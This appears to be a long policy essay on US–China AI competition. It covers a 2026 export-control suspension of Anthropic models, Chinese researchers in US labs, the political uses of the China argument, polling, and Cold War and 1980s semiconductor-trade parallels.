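Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. The model was a version of Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for finding software flaws, with safeguards against use for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give access to any foreign person in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for everyone, since it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

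The government used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The order's restriction on staff follows the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreigners under the rule. He thought the order could keep the models from some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

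David Sacks, by then a former White House AI czar but still advising the president, said the problem was that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another explanation from an anonymous source, who said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had already got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned this when they discussed the order.

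Whatever the motive, the order was poorly targeted at China. Anthropic already barred users in China and companies under Chinese control, so nearly everyone the order newly shut out was from somewhere else. One of the order's two legal grounds is a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreign person "without precedent". The government had also previously held that using software over the internet isn't an export. The House had passed its bill on remote access to chips in January partly because existing law didn't seem to cover such cases. An American legal software company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

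Allies got no special treatment. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quoted a source who gave the request "zero chance". At that week's G7 summit in France, Emmanuel Macron said his country wouldn't buy models that an American company could switch off overnight, and Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access.

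On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, a second letter let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Bove (2026), commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

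The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it damaged the idea of a democratic coalition more than the idea's critics had. Days earlier, Amodei had proposed that democracies share chips and defend each other against cyberattacks. Then the country that would lead this coalition made its first real decision about who could use a dangerous model, and it treated British cyber defenders the same as Chinese spies. Amodei had also asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that this order offered no such protection.

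The order may also have a lasting effect on ordinary users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A lab with such controls could obey the next order of this kind without cutting off its American customers, which would make the order easier to issue.

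### How many of the researchers are Chinese

No lab publishes the nationality of its researchers, so the best figures come from conference papers. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. In 2019, 27% of the authors working at American institutions had taken that degree in China and 31% in the United States. By 2022, the share with first degrees from China was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

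These figures include universities as well as companies, and they may not represent the frontier labs well, since those labs now publish little of their most important work. The scattered evidence from inside the companies is consistent with the figures, however. When Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence group in June 2025, he named 11 new researchers. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. New employees in Meta's AI division hear a joke that they should know two languages, the company's own programming language and Mandarin.

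Most of these researchers stay in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten who went back were an unusually accomplished group, though, and included Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin.

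*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) appears to find the opposite, but its sample is people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, which will naturally include many who went to China and few who took jobs at Google. Among the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Most of the 80 who had once had an American affiliation are there now, with methods they learned in the United States. These figures are good evidence that American training has helped a Chinese rival, but they tell us little about what Chinese researchers usually do.

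### Yao Shunyu leaves Anthropic

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024 after a research post at Berkeley, and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on 19 September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In his blog post *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), he attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent one that called China an "adversarial nation". Anthropic had used almost exactly those words when it announced the ownership rule two weeks before he left. He believed most of his colleagues would disagree with the phrase, but wrote, "I don't think there is a way for me to stay".

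He said that the other 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he couldn't share. He still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI. His post therefore doesn't prove that he would have left over the language alone, and one resignation isn't enough to tell how other Chinese employees feel. But it does show that a sentence written for customers and politicians can be part of why a lab loses someone who helped build its models. He went to Google, so the United States as a whole lost little in this case.

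The rule itself wouldn't have affected Yao, since it applies to corporate owners. His objection was to the phrase, which makes no such distinction.

### Suspicion, visas and spies

Chinese researchers have had more direct reasons to feel unwelcome. From 2018, proposals to restrict or even ban Chinese students, and long delays in renewing visas, left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which fell apart on closer investigation. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Several engineers told of customs officers who had confiscated and searched their electronic devices, or those of friends. Researchers told Metz and Tan that they were wary of leaving the country in case officials wouldn't let them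 back in. (China reportedly limits its own AI researchers' travel too.)

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. At least one proven case supports that concern. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. He was secretly working with Chinese technology companies when he stole them.

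Other examples are weaker than they sound. Metz and Tan call the fear of Chinese spies "not unfounded" and point to a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in early 2023. But they don't identify the hacker as Chinese, and a break-in by an outsider isn't evidence about employees' loyalty. Anthropic's distillation cases didn't involve its staff either. The largest transfer of capabilities to China that an American lab has documented happened through the lab's public product.

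It helps to sort the restrictions by what they test.

| Measure | What it tests | Who it can shut out without any wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts that appear to distill Claude | Conduct | Customers whose heavy use looks suspicious |
| OpenAI's block of 2024 | Location | Developers in China |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Where the controlling owner is based | Subsidiaries such as the dentists' software firm |
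| The order of 12 June | Nationality | All foreigners, including allies and Anthropic's own staff |

Tests of origin are easy to apply, because a lab can look up a company's owners more easily than it can judge their intentions. They also have some rational basis, since Beijing can put pressure on a researcher in California through relatives in China, which it can't do to most of her colleagues. But a determined cheat can easily evade such tests, judging by the 24,000 accounts, and they exclude many honest people. Tests of conduct would probably work better inside the labs. According to his indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account and had a colleague scan his badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. An employer can check for both behaviors in all employees, regardless of where they were born.

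If American institutions had shut out all 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample because ten would later work in China, they would have lost the 87 who stayed, and China would probably have gained many of them. Yang Zhilin already had a degree from Tsinghua when he arrived, and he might well have founded an AI company without going to Pittsburgh. That weakens the argument that keeping out one researcher like him matters more than losing dozens of ordinary ones. Sheehan thinks the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. The public evidence supports him, though it doesn't include successful spies.

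Recruitment now looks like a bigger problem than retention. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese ones rose from 11% to 28%. Chinese labs have become much better places to work, which would have kept more people at home even if American visas had been easy to get. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) argues that if the United States closes itself off further, it will have to pay to replace the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who used to come, and finds little sign that it is doing so on any scale.

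## One message for both American parties

Presidents of both parties have restricted China's access to American AI, and Republicans and Democrats in Congress usually agree that the United States must not lose to China. Republicans mostly use this argument to oppose regulation, Democrats mostly use it to ask for public investment, and people in both parties use it to demand tighter controls on chips.

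### The same fear from Schumer and Cruz

About a week after DeepSeek released R1, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". In the same speech, reproduced in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he offered to work with Republicans on the laws and investments he thought the country needed to win. He was already making this case in 2019, when he proposed that the government spend $100 billion on AI over five years. Axios' *A $100 billion proposal to boost U.S. AI funding* (2019) quotes him as saying that China was outspending the United States by three, four or five to one.

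Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

At that hearing, Cruz credited America's success with the internet to the light regulation of the 1990s (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025, transcript). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she too wanted to "win against China", but she asked for continued funding for the National Science Foundation, more electricians, and federal technical standards. She also praised the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek* reports that Zoe Lofgren, a House Democrat, made a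 similar case against the Trump administration's cuts to research agencies.

Democrats have also used China as a reason to regulate. Abiri quotes a 2023 speech in which Schumer feared that China's ruling party might overtake the United States and "set the rules of the game", a fear that would give Congress a reason to write its own rules quickly.

Many politicians can use the argument because it doesn't commit them to a particular policy. To get from "we must beat China" to a policy, they need a second claim, for example that rules slow companies down or that federal money speeds them up. Most of the disagreement is about that second claim, and talking about China doesn't settle it. Cruz's evidence was that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. But he attributed the difference to shale oil and gas as well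 as technology, and America's population has also grown faster. The comparison is very little evidence about whether a safety test for AI models would help China.

### Containment and diffusion

Cruz and Cantwell did agree on the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. Both had urged the administration not to adopt it. The dispute over chips divides each party, and people's positions depend largely on what they think winning means.

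For Biden's senior officials, competition with China increasingly meant reaching AGI first. Transformer cites an Axios report from January 2025 that "every background conversation" with them came back to China. On that view, delaying China justified losing a lot of chip sales. Anthropic still makes this case, partly through people who made it while in government. Tarun Chhabra, who testified to the Senate for Anthropic in 2025, had earlier advised the Biden White House on technology. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

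Trump's advisers mostly doubted that AGI was close, so they had less reason to think a delay would be decisive. David Sacks wanted the world to run on the American "stack", meaning chips, cloud services and models that work together. He argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Nvidia, which would sell the chips, said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Lisa Su, who runs its rival AMD, took a middle position. She told an Axios audience that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but that spreading American technology abroad was "a good thing".

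| | Containment | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Reaching the most powerful AI first | Having most of the world use American AI |
| Main tool | Denying China advanced chips | Exporting American chips and models |
| Measure of success | The gap between the best models | Market share |
| Government backers | Biden's officials, and many in Congress from both parties | Trump's AI advisers |
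| Company backers | Anthropic | Nvidia |
| Main risk | China builds its own chip industry sooner | American chips help China catch up |

The AI Action Plan that Trump launched in July 2025 mostly reflects the second column. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. It calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more government purchases of AI (especially by the Pentagon), and pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws. Trump said at the launch that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). But the plan also includes containment measures. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases, notes that the plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and wider limits on chipmaking equipment, alongside exports of the full American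 stack to allies.

The administration's decisions about China have been just as mixed. Three months before the plan, it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then let them resume that summer, which annoyed Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Trump then announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review such sales case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

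Schumer attacked the H200 decision in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*. He pointed out that on the day Trump announced it, his own Justice Department had said of smuggled chips that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". Many conservatives also prefer containment. Feith, a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that export controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

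Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to DeepSeek's investors contain evidence for both camps. He complained of a chip shortage, which suggests that containment works, but he also saw the opening for Chinese chips that Sacks had warned about. The two effects occur on different timescales, so the choice of policy depends on how soon one expects the most important advances in AI. Someone who expects them within three years can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in ten years.

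### A study of the argument's uses

The history in *Transformer* comes largely from a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim, Liu and Snell, which covers the argument from 2017 onwards and examines what the companies that used it wanted. According to *Transformer*, the evidence consists of advertisements, lobbying papers, testimony to Congress, political donations, and the careers of officials who moved between government and industry. The article also compares American claims about China with Chinese policy documents and the views of China specialists.

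Companies have used the democracies-versus-China argument to support different and sometimes opposing policies. In public statements, Anthropic has used it to ask for tighter chip controls and Nvidia to ask for looser ones, while OpenAI attached it to nearly every request in its 2025 submission.

It is much harder to show that the argument changed policy. Palantir and Scale AI, for instance, cited China when they pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and the department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But AI improved enormously over those years, so the Pentagon had good reasons to want more of it anyway. Examples in which someone mentioned China don't show what would have happened if nobody had. A better test would compare similar bills where lobbyists did and didn't use the argument, or at least count its failures as well as its successes.

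Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits *Transformer*. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for work at research institutes that helped shape Biden's containment policy. The article discloses these links and criticises those institutes too, which makes a bias in their favour less likely.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told *Transformer* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Two fights over regulation suggest this is an exaggeration.

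### SB 1047 and the moratorium

The first was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Democratic legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He said the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans. Lobbying may well have influenced him, but there is little sign that the China argument persuaded him.

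The second fight was national. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements that said "we can't let China get the upper hand" and the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

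Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. She worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy, and the China argument addressed neither concern. Other Republicans disliked Washington overriding the states. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz had championed the moratorium and voted against it only once it was clearly going to lose. Still, a Republican Senate had rejected the policy that the party's China argument was supposed to justify. The administration kept trying by other means. According to The Oxford Blue's *How did AI turn political*, Trump signed an executive order against differing state rules in December 2025 and proposed a single federal framework the following March.

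Congress is far more united when a measure is aimed directly at China. The House passed its January 2026 bill on remote access to chips by a huge majority. Newsday reports that a bipartisan group had earlier introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, on the day John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, declared "a new Cold War". Most Americans would give up little under these measures. The moratorium would have taken away protections that voters in many states already had, and a foreign threat was a weaker argument for doing that.

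### Advertisements and election money

Companies and their allies have spent heavily on promoting the democracies-versus-China argument. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a newspaper advertisement aimed at the new president, with a printed code that linked to a letter containing a five-point plan. Wang had already told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

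The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, addressed the public in 2025 through Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". OpenAI and Google were making a similar argument to the White House at the time. The argument was not entirely new. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that companies had also cited the race with China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws.

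The largest sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It supports candidates of both parties, through one affiliate for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

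All this spending is good evidence that the sponsors expect the message to work. Whether it does work on voters is a separate question.

### Trump turns on Amodei

When Amodei called for slower AI progress in an essay on 12 September 2026, he tried to reconcile this with the China argument. He wrote that the United States shouldn't slow down so much that China overtakes it, because a Chinese lead would put the world in "grave danger". Altman and Musk both supported the essay.

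Trump replied two days later on his social network, Truth Social. *Politicians to Humanity* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews, quotes the post. Trump described public opposition to unrestrained AI as "a SICK conspiracy" that helps only China, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had said the day before that Congress should hold back because of China and leave safety to the developers, even though the heads of three leading developers had just agreed that AI was moving too quickly.

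Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead of China. They differ over whether it can slow down without losing its lead. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes the underlying problem as two stories with opposite implications. If AI might escape human control, countries should slow down together, but if it decides a contest with an adversary, each should go as fast as it can. Many of the most important people in AI policy, it adds, want to believe both. Amodei's answer is that chip controls let America do some of each. Trump had loosened those controls, and to him a slowdown looked like a gift to Beijing. (The quarrel didn't last long, judging by their dinner later that month.)

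Populists in both parties object to the argument more deeply, because they care less about whether America beats China than about which Americans benefit. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists earlier in 2026. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Kelly said that American politicians who wanted more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. On the right, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said in 2025 that she hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for the budget bill and would have opposed it. Republican Senator Josh Hawley joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing mandatory federal testing of advanced models.

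They can appeal to many voters who are unhappy about AI. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of voters feel positive about AI and 46% feel negative. It presents this discontent as a concern on the grounds that AI is essential to American power.

### What voters want from the race

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it mattered little or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54% to 34%), and people over 64 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White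 House's view of AI as a competition for dominance.

Americans are also more likely to think they are losing the AI race than winning it. In Pew's survey, 36% said that China was more advanced in AI, 12% said that the United States was, and a third weren't sure. The best models are American, so the warnings about China may have led people to overestimate its progress.

However, people usually favour safety when pollsters make them choose. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. Support was lower among Republicans, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, a survey by the same firm, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, found that 62% of voters wanted strict rules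 even if they slowed innovation, while 20% wanted fewer rules. The wording of that question encouraged support by offering rules that make AI "safe and fair", which few people would turn down. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups that want protection from AI companies.

Change Research also found that majorities across party lines want to keep America's lead and slow China down. In a 2024 poll reported by Time, 63% of respondents wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, with support from 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. Many Americans, like Amodei, seem to want to restrict China and regulate companies at home. Politicians can ignore them fairly safely as long as few people choose a candidate because of AI.

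### Does mentioning China change minds?

The best clue is a survey that America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, conducted before DeepSeek became famous. It asked the same people about AI development twice. At first, 66% wanted policies that limit rapid development and 19% wanted policies that allow it. The pollsters then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for limits fell to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%. Limits still led, but by 17 points instead of 47.

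That is a large shift for a few survey questions, and probably larger than a real campaign would produce. The survey included no arguments for the other side and had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China. People may also have guessed what the pollsters hoped to hear.

A proper test would show the China argument to a random half of the respondents and then ask everyone about the same regulation. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers have tested how messages about AI's benefits and dangers affect support for regulation, but those messages weren't about China.

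The nearest equivalent is a 2019 experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short articles or none. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, the second that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the third gave a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said whether they wanted more spending on military AI and whether they wanted cooperation with China. The nationalist article had little effect. Only the second article clearly changed opinions, and it reduced support for military spending.

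This is mildly discouraging for anyone who relies on the China argument, but the experiment predates ChatGPT and included no questions about regulation. All participants, including those given no article, first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. The nationalist article may have had little effect because they had already seen most of its message.

People who accept the argument may not draw the conclusion its sponsors want. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

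## Earlier industries that invoked a foreign rival

Before AI companies warned Washington about a foreign rival, the Air Force did so over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, chip makers over Japan in the 1980s, and Facebook over China in 2018 and 2019. The government ran its own campaign against Huawei's telecoms equipment around the time of Facebook's warnings. In each case one can ask whether the threat was real, who gained from the response, whether the response worked, and whether it outlasted the threat.

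### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American analysts could see very little of what it did next, and their forecasts far exceeded the number of missiles it deployed. A *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the State Department, forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, with Air Force intelligence near the top of that range. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that the Soviet Union had installed four of its first model, the R-7, by mid-1960 and never deployed any more of them. If those four were still its only ICBMs a year later, the forecast was 35 to 50 times the actual number.

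The Air Force had an interest in a high estimate of Soviet missiles, since it would operate most of the missiles and bombers that the United States built in response. So did John F. Kennedy, who could blame the gap on the Republicans in the 1960 election. But agencies with less to gain accepted the same range of estimates, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The CIA's draft *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepted that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but blamed the surge in Soviet missile and space flights that began in 1957, though the agency was defending its own record. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and estimated ICBM numbers more accurately, which suggests that the estimates depended a good deal on analysts' starting assumptions.

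According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful CORONA spy satellite mission reduced the uncertainty about Soviet missiles in August 1960, but only in late 1961 did analysts have proof from satellite photographs that Siberia held no hidden missile fields. The American build-up had begun by then, and it continued until the Air Force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos later in the decade.

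The evidence about Chinese AI is much better, because outsiders can test the open models. Exaggerations about unreleased models or Beijing's intentions would be harder to catch.

### The chip makers' petition of 1985

Japan's challenge to the American chip industry was real. In 1978 American companies had 70% of the world market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, and Japanese companies had less than 30%. By 1986 the American share was 20% and the Japanese share was around 75%.

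*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), by the economic historian Douglas Irwin, gives mostly commercial reasons for Japanese chipmakers' gains over American ones. Japanese companies spent about 28% of their sales on new plants and equipment, compared with 16% for American ones, and their banks supported them through recessions. Their chips also had fewer defects, as Hewlett-Packard, a large customer, reported in 1981. The strong dollar made American exports expensive. Irwin was not a detached observer, because in 1986 and 1987 he worked for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which was sceptical of the industry's demands.

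The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), founded by executives of five chip companies in 1977, blamed the Japanese government. It had a legal reason to do so, because Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 let companies seek help against unfair foreign trade practices, but Washington had so far used it only against the policies of foreign governments. The SIA claimed that Japan had given its chip makers between $507 million and $2 billion from 1976 to 1982. Irwin calls Japan's formal support "modest at best". US government economists pointed out that the United States spent ten times as much public money on chip research as Japan in 1986, though mostly for defence.

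The SIA filed its petition on 14 June 1985, during a slump. The price of one common memory chip had fallen from $31 to $3 in little more than a year. The SIA said in the petition that American companies had 83% of their home market and 55% of Europe's, but only 11% of Japan's. It took this as a sign of hidden barriers, but could not name a current Japanese rule that kept its members out. Lost market share explained only about a quarter of the fall in American companies' revenue that year. The rest came from weak demand, which hurt Japanese companies too.

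The industry was divided. IBM made chips for its own computers and bought many more, so it wanted low prices, and the SIA dropped a request for import restrictions to keep companies like IBM on its side. Micron, a small Idaho company that sold only memory chips, wanted protection. Ten days after the petition, it filed its own complaint accusing Japanese companies of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices.

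Security officials also disagreed. The CIA worried about dependence on foreign chips, a Pentagon faction wanted to keep buying cheap ones from Japan, and the National Security Council opposed any trade action against an ally.

### The 1986 agreement and who profited from it

The two governments reached an agreement on 30 July 1986. SIA representatives often sat in an adjacent room during the talks to tell the American negotiators what the industry would accept. Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips in the United States below minimum prices calculated for each company by the US Commerce Department, and to monitor export prices elsewhere. In a secret letter, it also recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. By early 1987 Washington thought Japan was keeping neither promise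 fully, and in April Ronald Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools.

Japan's trade ministry made companies produce and export less, the only way it knew to raise export prices. Clyde Prestowitz, who had championed the American chip industry inside the Commerce Department, later described the result as "a government-led cartel". American computer makers had to pay more for memory chips. There were stories of traders who bought chips cheaply in Asia and smuggled them in by car from Canada or Mexico. A full boot held about 25,000 chips and could save the buyer more than $40,000.

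Irwin cites a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott of who gained and lost. American chip makers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. The industry kept or added about 2,300 jobs, at a cost to buyers of more than $500,000 per job.

Few American companies benefited from higher memory prices, because most had already left the business. Only Texas Instruments and Micron still sold DRAMs on the open market, and none of the companies that had left returned. Higher prices also helped new competitors enter the market. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, puts South Korea's share of American chip imports at roughly 8% in 1988 and 15% in 1989, though a change in customs categories makes the exact increase uncertain. Samsung, the leading Korean company, had licensed its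 memory technology from Micron in 1983, and in 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against it.

The market-share target was more successful. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.6% in late 1986 to 20.2% at the end of 1992, and Irwin thinks pressure from the trade ministry probably helped. He still considers the industry's demands "in some ways outrageous", and he faults American trade officials for adopting its position without any independent idea of what would be best for the economy.

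Irwin doubts that the agreement revived the industry, since its price rules mostly covered chips that American companies no longer made. Intel did well by selling microprocessors, which were more profitable and harder for competitors to match. The best counterexample is Micron, which might not have survived without the agreement. Its sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and it is still a major memory maker.

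The fear of Japan faded during the 1990s, but American chip makers kept using the trade laws against Korean and Taiwanese competitors until the mid-2000s. For part of that time, Bown points out, one arm of the government agreed with Micron that its competitors' prices were too low while another was investigating memory makers for conspiring to keep prices too high. A Micron executive pleaded guilty to obstructing that investigation.

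### Sematech

The industry also got research money. In 1987 American chip companies set up Sematech, a consortium to improve manufacturing methods, which soon had 14 members. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, the Defense Department was to provide $500 million over five years, and industry was to match it. Supporters said American companies needed such help to compete with Japan's conglomerates and government-financed research.

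The membership terms suited large companies. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2%, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Foreign-owned companies could not join, even if they had factories in the United States.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the research spending of Sematech's members with that of other chip companies and estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their spending by about $300 million a year. They think it mainly saved members from duplicating each other's work. In their model, a dollar of Sematech's research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles the total, Sematech's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own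 research by 28θ% of sales, which lowers its total research spending, including the fee, by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) found substantial errors in that study's reported results and could not get stable estimates even with more data. One set of their figures puts the reduction at about 2% of sales, which would make θ about 0.11, meaning that a dollar of Sematech's research replaced only 11 cents of a member's own. Membership was still a bargain because other companies and taxpayers supplied 27 of every 28 dollars.

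Irwin and Klenow argue that companies have a strong incentive to pay for this sort of sharing themselves, so it doesn't justify a subsidy. Flamm and Wang object that we can't tell from lower research spending why companies cooperated or whether they needed public money. They are most confident that members kept paying for Sematech, and paid more than before, after federal funding ended in 1996. This is good evidence that the research was useful to members, and it suggests that by then they could manage without the government's half of the funding.

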